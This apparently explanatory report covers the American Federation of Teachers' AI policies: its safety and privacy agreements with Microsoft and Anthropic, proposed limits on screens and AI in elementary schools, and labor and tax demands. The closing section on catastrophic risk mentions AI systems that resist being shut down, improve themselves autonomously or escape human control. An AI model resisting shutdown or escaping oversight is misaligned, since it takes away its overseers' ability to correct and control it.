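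Microsoft also signed without one of the required certifications, ISO 42001, an international standard for how an organization manages its AI systems. The memorandum allows this if the company is pursuing the certification and names a target date. Microsoft's target is December 31, 2027, almost 16 months into the two-year term.

### How Anthropic's agreement differs

Anthropic's memorandum, also published as the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), is 29 pages long and uses the same template as Microsoft's. The definitions, the two-year term and the core of the training ban are almost word for word the same. The unions' announcement summarized the memorandum as three enforceable principles, but Anthropic is bound to all ten.

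The agreements differ most in how districts get the protections. Anthropic's apply automatically to its existing agreements with districts that use Claude for Teachers, according to the AFT's account in NJTODAY.NEWS's *Teachers unions, Anthropic sign binding AI safety and privacy pact for schools* (2026). *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) also reports that the terms would apply to existing agreements. The memorandum still refers to customers who have "opted in", so Anthropic is presumably treating its current districts as if they had. This is better for districts, because many will never file a request.

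The products also differ. Claude is closed to users under 18, so the rules on student agents and companion features barely apply to it. Student data reaches Claude when a teacher uploads an essay or a class list, and that data has the same protection as if the student had typed it.

Teachers who signed up for Claude for Teachers on their own appear to fall outside the agreement, because the definition requires a contract between the company and a school or district. The Decoder reported at launch that Anthropic had promised not to train on these teachers' data. The free package also includes the programming tool Claude Code and the agent Cowork. Neither was made mainly for schools, and it isn't clear that the Standard covers them.

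The addenda contain each company's special terms. Microsoft's include the late date for ISO 42001 certification and exempt Speaker Coach and Speaker Progress, which help students practice public speaking, from the limits on biometric and behavioral data. Anthropic shouldn't need extra time for ISO 42001, since it reports that it already holds the certification for its AI management system.

A district's remedies against Anthropic also depend on contract terms that the company wrote in advance. Anthropic's *U.S. K-12 Public Sector Addendum* (2026), in force since August 28, applies the law of the district's home state to the contract and removes the arbitration clause only where that law forbids it. In other states, a district that accuses Anthropic of misusing student data might have to take its case to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and the public would learn less about it.

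### Who else has signed, and how many districts

OpenAI doesn't appear to have signed. In September, Weingarten told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "expressed willingness", and OpenAI told the AP it was discussing an agreement with the union. On December 2, Keierleber's *Microsoft Pledges to Bake Safety Into AI for Schools* named only Microsoft and Anthropic as adopters. The template seems to have been ready for OpenAI to sign, since its example of a product that stores no prompts is an OpenAI service. For now, a district using ChatGPT for Teachers can't get the Standard through the AFT's agreements.

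An agreement with Google would have wider coverage, because the company is the leading supplier of education technology to American schools. Weingarten contacted Google before the Microsoft announcement, hoping it would join. By mid-September it hadn't said whether it would offer similar protections.

Justin Spelhaug, who runs Microsoft's work with schools, told Keierleber that about two dozen districts had expressed interest in adding the terms to their contracts with the company. The United States has roughly 13,000 districts, and the interested ones may not sign. But the option had been open for only a month, and school systems are slow to change contracts. The AFT (2026) claims that the Anthropic agreement covers "thousands" of schools. If that is right, Anthropic has probably brought more schools under the Standard than Microsoft has, despite being the smaller supplier to schools, because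 it made the Standard the default.

### Objections

Fairplay, a nonprofit that campaigns for children's safety online, praised the unions' effort, according to Common Dreams' *As Congress Fails to Take Action on AI*. Its executive director, Josh Golin, told the AP that the safety provisions were meaningful but would work only if all the AI companies signed. Schools also use thousands of AI products from smaller firms. Some of those firms may struggle to afford the required certifications and yearly security tests, in which case mostly large companies would adopt the Standard.

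Golin also said the agreement avoids the question of whether AI belongs in classrooms, and at what age. Districts can switch products off by grade, but the Standard sets no minimum age. The AFT is pursuing age limits separately. Golin worried that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use a product. The memorandum calls the Standard a "seal of excellence", which could encourage this.

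Kelly Clancy, a Brooklyn parent who campaigned for a moratorium on AI in New York's schools, called the agreement "a giant nothingburger" that failed to deal with AI's effects on well-being and learning. Spelhaug replied that the terms answer some of the critics' concerns. He conceded that casual use of AI without a teacher's oversight can hold students back, but argued that AI can be valuable when it helps them study their materials in depth. Microsoft published a guide for parents on December 2, four days before the memorandum's 90-day deadline.

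Clancy's complaint is too strong about well-being, given the companion ban and the required protocols for messages about suicide and violence. But it is accurate about learning, since none of the ten principles requires a company to show that its product helps students learn.

Weingarten called the agreement the "first of its kind", but Amelia Vance, the student privacy lawyer, told Keierleber that it was far from the first industry-led effort. Districts could already negotiate their own privacy terms, so the agreement mainly helps those without the lawyers or bargaining power to get good ones. It gives families less that they can enforce. If Microsoft fails to produce the promised guides, only the academy can act, and only through the cure process.

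The same restriction applies to a study that Microsoft must fund within 12 months. The study will examine how well AI products in schools work for different groups of students, including those with disabilities. The academy or an independent academic institution picks the researchers, who control the methods and publication, and Microsoft may not edit or delay the results. These are good terms for company-funded research. However, the wording doesn't make clear whether the peer-reviewed results or only the funding is due by September 2027. The study is also about equity and accessibility, so it may not show parents like Clancy whether the tools improve learning.

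## What does the union want from schools and lawmakers on AI?

The AFT wants elementary schools to keep AI tools away from pupils, and the earliest grades to avoid screens almost entirely. It wants lawmakers to tax technology companies and set binding rules for AI, and it opposes a federal law that would override state laws. On catastrophic risk, the union signed a declaration calling for a conditional ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and on December 1, 2026, Weingarten called for a pause on the most dangerous systems.

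### From guardrails to restrictions

The union's 2024 document, *Commonsense Guardrails for Using Advanced Technology in Schools*, set out nine core principles that the AFT said were meant to keep students and families informed and protected. As the title suggests, it covered how schools should use technology, not whether they should. Weingarten took a similar position in July 2025, the month the academy opened, telling members that skeptics ask the right questions but that "we have to engage" to make AI better, Education Week (2025) reported.

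Her emphasis had changed by the following spring. In *Devices down, eyes up, hands-on*, a speech at the National Press Club in Washington on May 27, Weingarten (2026) proposed ten points for schools "in the AI era". Sparks noted that less than a year earlier the union had wanted a "seat at the table" with technology companies, and that it was now trying to keep much student AI use out of classrooms.

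In a June column for the AFT, Weingarten traced her change of mind to a conversation with Jonathan Haidt, the author of *The Anxious Generation*, at the union's book club. She called it her "OMG moment". Haidt is best known for warning about phones and social media, so the limits on classroom AI seem to come from a broader worry about screens.

### What the speech proposed

For pupils, the plan works out roughly as follows:

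| Grades | Screens | AI tools that pupils use |
|---|---|---|
| Prekindergarten to second grade | None, including for online tests, without a compelling reason such as a special need | None |
| Third grade to the end of elementary school | Yes | None |
| Middle and high school | Yes | Only under an educator's supervision |

Weingarten also wants a total ban on companion chatbots, which simulate human relationships, until "at least age 16". Schools can block them on their own devices but not on a teenager's phone, so a total ban would need legislation.

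The proposed screen ban starts in prekindergarten in the text of Weingarten's speech, but in kindergarten in the AFT's announcement of the Microsoft agreement in September. The speech is the better guide to what she proposed, though the union may since have dropped prekindergarten or worded the announcement carelessly.

Four more of the ten points concern technology:

- **Privacy.** AI providers would have to meet a binding safety and privacy standard, and schools could not use those that refuse. If the test is signing the academy's Standard, the rule would for now shut out ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't appear to have signed.
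- **Research.** An independent consortium would study teaching methods and the effects of screens and AI. It could pool public and philanthropic money or work through the Education Department's research arm, but the companies whose products it studies could not pay for it.
- **Tax.** A "tech tax" would fall on large technology companies' earnings and some of their operations, possibly including hardware or data processing. Weingarten gave no rate.
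- **Authorship and academic freedom.** The law and employment contracts would protect people's work from AI companies, and educators would decide how to use technology in their own classrooms.

The other four points are about active learning, basic skills and civics, student well-being, and school funding.

Some of these proposals conflict with each other or with what the union has done since. A second-grade teacher can't both decide how to use technology in class and obey a ban on screens. Microsoft must fund a study under its agreement with the academy, but four months earlier Weingarten had ruled out that kind of funding for the consortium.

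The tax is the least developed of the proposals. Weingarten argued that technology companies should pay for the harm AI does to other people, such as lost jobs, higher energy bills and pollution. She cited an estimate that 16,000 workers lose their jobs to AI each month. Sparks reported that the money would go toward easing job losses, but that it wasn't clear whether only companies making AI tools would pay. The choice of what to tax also matters. If "earnings" means profits, an AI company that loses money would pay nothing, however many jobs its products replaced. A tax on data processing would apply to that company, but would probably also raise the price of AI for schools.

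### How good is the evidence?

Weingarten's main statistical evidence came from Jared Cooney Horvath, a neuroscientist who looked at how test scores changed after states expanded technology in schools. Fourth and eighth graders' scores on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a federal test, had been rising for years before the expansion, then shifted toward decline, often sharply. Weingarten conceded that correlation is not causation, but said Horvath cites research finding the same pattern across countries, grades and subjects.

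This is some evidence against laptops in classrooms but little evidence about AI, because by Weingarten's account many schools began handing out laptops in the 2010s, before ChatGPT existed. In the same speech, Weingarten said that 42 states devote a smaller share of their economies to public schools than they did in 2006, and that funding cuts hurt students' results. If she is right about the cuts, they may explain part of the fall in scores that she linked to technology.

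Most of Weingarten's other evidence is also about screens. She cited research that people learn more from print than from digital text, and more when they take notes on paper. Sweden is returning to printed textbooks, and research in Estonia linked more screen time for young children to weaker language skills. In Dallas, library checkouts rose 24% in the first year of a school phone ban. In a survey of 3,000 teachers, 88% said their students' attention spans were getting shorter. But she also cited the cognitive scientist Dan Willingham, who thinks students can still pay attention but are less willing to, because schoolwork bores them compared with what they find online.

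Weingarten's argument about AI itself is based on cognitive offloading, or students letting chatbots think for them. Sari Beth Rosenberg, a history teacher in New York City, told Sparks that students who rely on AI for critical thinking will never develop it. This is plausible, and probably more worrying for a child still learning to read than for a 17-year-old. But Weingarten cited no study of elementary pupils using AI, and by calling for a research consortium she tacitly admits that the evidence is thin.

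The better argument for the elementary ban is caution. Young children probably lose little by waiting a few years for AI, while a habit of giving up on hard problems could be difficult to undo. Weingarten said technology in schools had been "a huge experiment on kids", and schools that have not yet bought AI tutors can easily avoid another.

Even a cautious ban would need exceptions. The screen ban has one for pupils with special needs, but the speech mentions none for the AI ban. Read literally, the AI ban would take away a tool that reads text aloud to a fourth grader with dyslexia, or one that translates instructions for a child who has just arrived in the country. It would also stop researchers from testing AI with elementary pupils in school, so the consortium would struggle to find out whether the ban was right.

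Supporters of classroom AI don't seem to have answered the speech directly. The closest thing to a reply is education economist Eric Hanushek's more general argument, in the Hoover Institution's *What Role Should AI Play in the Classroom?* (2026), that debates about AI shouldn't distract from improving what students learn. By that standard, a school should keep an AI tutor only if it raises achievement, whatever the pupils' ages. Rosenberg shares the worry about critical thinking but thinks schools need to work with the companies and teach students to use AI, since students already use it.

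### Training teachers while keeping AI from pupils

The union's two policies are mostly compatible. A teacher can use AI to prepare a lesson that pupils then do on paper. In middle and high school, the plan requires educators to supervise students' use of AI, which they can't do well without understanding it. The AFT says the academy covers both the use and misuse of AI tools. Elementary teachers also need to know about privacy, because a ban on AI tools for pupils doesn't stop a teacher from uploading pupils' essays to one.

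The union's plan and the academy's training are harder to reconcile when the training covers products that pupils use. The academy's early workshops covered Khanmigo, which includes a tutor for students. A high school teacher can use that tutor in class, but under the union's own plan an elementary teacher should not.

The worry about lost skills also applies to teachers. Leah Van Dassor, who leads the AFT's affiliate in St. Paul, Minnesota, told Sparks that it would be "awesome" if AI made the job faster and easier, as long as people still used their own critical thinking to make the important decisions. The speech includes no comparable limit on how much of a teacher's work AI may do.

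### New York and Los Angeles

In early September 2026, New York City's public schools adopted what the AFT calls a ban on screens and AI "in the younger years". This was a sharp change from the spring, when the school system was preparing general AI guidance. The UFT supports the ban, and in a joint announcement a week later, the UFT and AFT presented their agreement with Microsoft as building on it.

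The Los Angeles school district had already decided in April to ban screens in kindergarten and first grade and cap their use by older students, according to Weingarten. Her proposal also covers second grade.

The AFT lists both cities as having adopted a framework similar to the one in the speech, along with New York State United Teachers. New York State United Teachers is the AFT's own state affiliate, so its support shows agreement within the union but doesn't by itself change anything in classrooms. Los Angeles can't have been following the speech, because it made its decision a month earlier. Weingarten cited the city as evidence that such limits were already catching on.

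The union has a better claim to influence in New York, where the UFT represents the city's teachers and the ban came about three months after the speech. Weingarten said the city had adopted "our framework", but the union's claim rests mainly on its own announcement. Parents such as Kelly Clancy, the critic of the Microsoft agreement, had also been pressing for restrictions, and the city could have arrived at similar rules by listening to them. The union and the parents probably both influenced the city, though it is hard to say how much.

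### Jobs and state laws

The AFT began asking Congress to regulate AI before it had a plan for classrooms. In 2023, after a forum held by Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, Weingarten said in an AFT statement that AI held promise but raised "serious concerns for democracy and humankind". When Schumer proposed a framework for legislation, the AFT welcomed its attention to displaced workers and its call for companies to explain how their systems work.

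Weingarten told Sparks that by 2026 she expected AI to come up in "virtually every contract negotiation". The St. Paul local has already put language on AI into its contract. But at an event on Capitol Hill in April with Senator Bernie Sanders and other labor leaders, Weingarten asked why unions should deal with AI "contract by contract" when it was a national issue, according to the AFT. Her own privacy standard has the same weakness, since it spreads one company and one district at a time.

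Sanders called for a moratorium on data centers at the event. The union's account doesn't record Weingarten endorsing that. She called for national rules and objected to the Trump administration's efforts to stop states from making their own. She repeated that objection in May in *The Race Around AI*.

The union wants federal rules on AI, but it opposes the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a federal framework that would override state AI laws. When Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the bill, Weingarten and the flight attendants' leader Sara Nelson answered "Hard no". In the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*, they called it a giveaway to the AI industry at workers' expense. Demanding federal rules is consistent with rejecting this bill, since a federal law can set a minimum and let states go further.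 The union's classroom demands also depend on state and local governments, which run the schools.

On September 15, Weingarten also asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to investigate the "rapid debt-laden expansion" of the AI sector, which includes the academy's funders. The AFT described the expansion as a threat to its members' retirement security. Weingarten fears that a crash would spread from a few highly valued companies to pensions and public budgets.

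### Authorship and automation in colleges

AFT members in colleges produce much of the writing and teaching material that AI companies might want. The union's higher education page, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), lists research, authorship, intellectual property and fair pay among the questions AI has reopened. It calls the prospect of fully autonomous services a "generational threat to campus labor".

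If a university licenses a lecturer's recorded classes to an AI company, the lecturer may lose the income from that work and, eventually, the job of teaching the course. In her May speech, Weingarten asked the federal government to update intellectual property law to protect human work, and asked employers to protect it in their contracts with AI companies. Contract protections could help sooner, because a faculty union can bargain for them without waiting for Congress.

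The Microsoft and Anthropic agreements cover schools, not colleges. In December Weingarten said the union was starting parallel work in higher education and developing frameworks for AI in healthcare and public services.

### Superintelligence and catastrophic risk

The AFT was among the organizations that signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles published that March, according to The Verge's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026). The declaration calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably. It also opposes systems that can improve themselves autonomously or resist being shut down.

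The AFL-CIO's technology institute was more guarded. In a separate statement, it supported the "spirit" of the principles but put more weight on labor rights and warned against conceding that AI adoption is inevitable. Weingarten comes closer to conceding this. She said in May that AI "is here to stay".

Public concern that AI could cause human extinction rose sharply in September. On September 9, the day the AFT announced its agreement with Microsoft, the researcher Jacob Coxon said he had resigned from Anthropic over that risk. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge of attention over the following days, as the heads of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown. President Trump wanted to speed up AI development, according to CBS News (*In Washington, unlikely bedfellows like Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon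 talk*, 2026).

Six days after the resignation, Weingarten spoke at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the declaration, organized the event to press Congress to act faster on AI. NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026) presented the pairing of Sanders and Bannon, a former Trump White House adviser, as a sign that AI was upending political alliances.

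The World Socialist Web Site attacked Weingarten for sharing a platform with Bannon, whom it calls a fascist, and described the gathering as a "red-brown alliance". The objection has some force for a union that accuses the Trump administration of undermining public education, because a joint appearance can make Bannon look more respectable to its members. But the AFT wants Congress to pass laws, and a campaign with supporters in both parties is more likely to succeed. Speaking at the same all-day event doesn't commit Weingarten to anything else Bannon believes.

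The AFT president's September 20 column for the union, *AI safety must be the priority* (2026), urged officials to make safety as important as innovation. She called warnings that rogue AI agents could dominate or even extinguish humanity "no longer the stuff of science fiction", in a line quoted by VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

On December 1, Weingarten (2026) went further in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, calling for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier (most advanced) AI systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would last until there are enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their own capabilities in ways that could escape human control. The declaration had already opposed self-improving systems, so the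 pause was the main new demand.

Weingarten offers no test for which systems count as potentially catastrophic. If these include the next models from OpenAI and Anthropic, she is asking two of the academy's funders to stop their most important work. She rejects competition between nations as an excuse for inaction, but doesn't explain how a pause would bind developers outside the United States.

Weingarten called for the pause as the union's president more than four months after its convention, so the delegates had no chance to vote on it. They had voted on the elementary school ban and the technology tax. The declaration carries the AFT's own name, so the conditional ban on superintelligence is more clearly a union position than the pause is.
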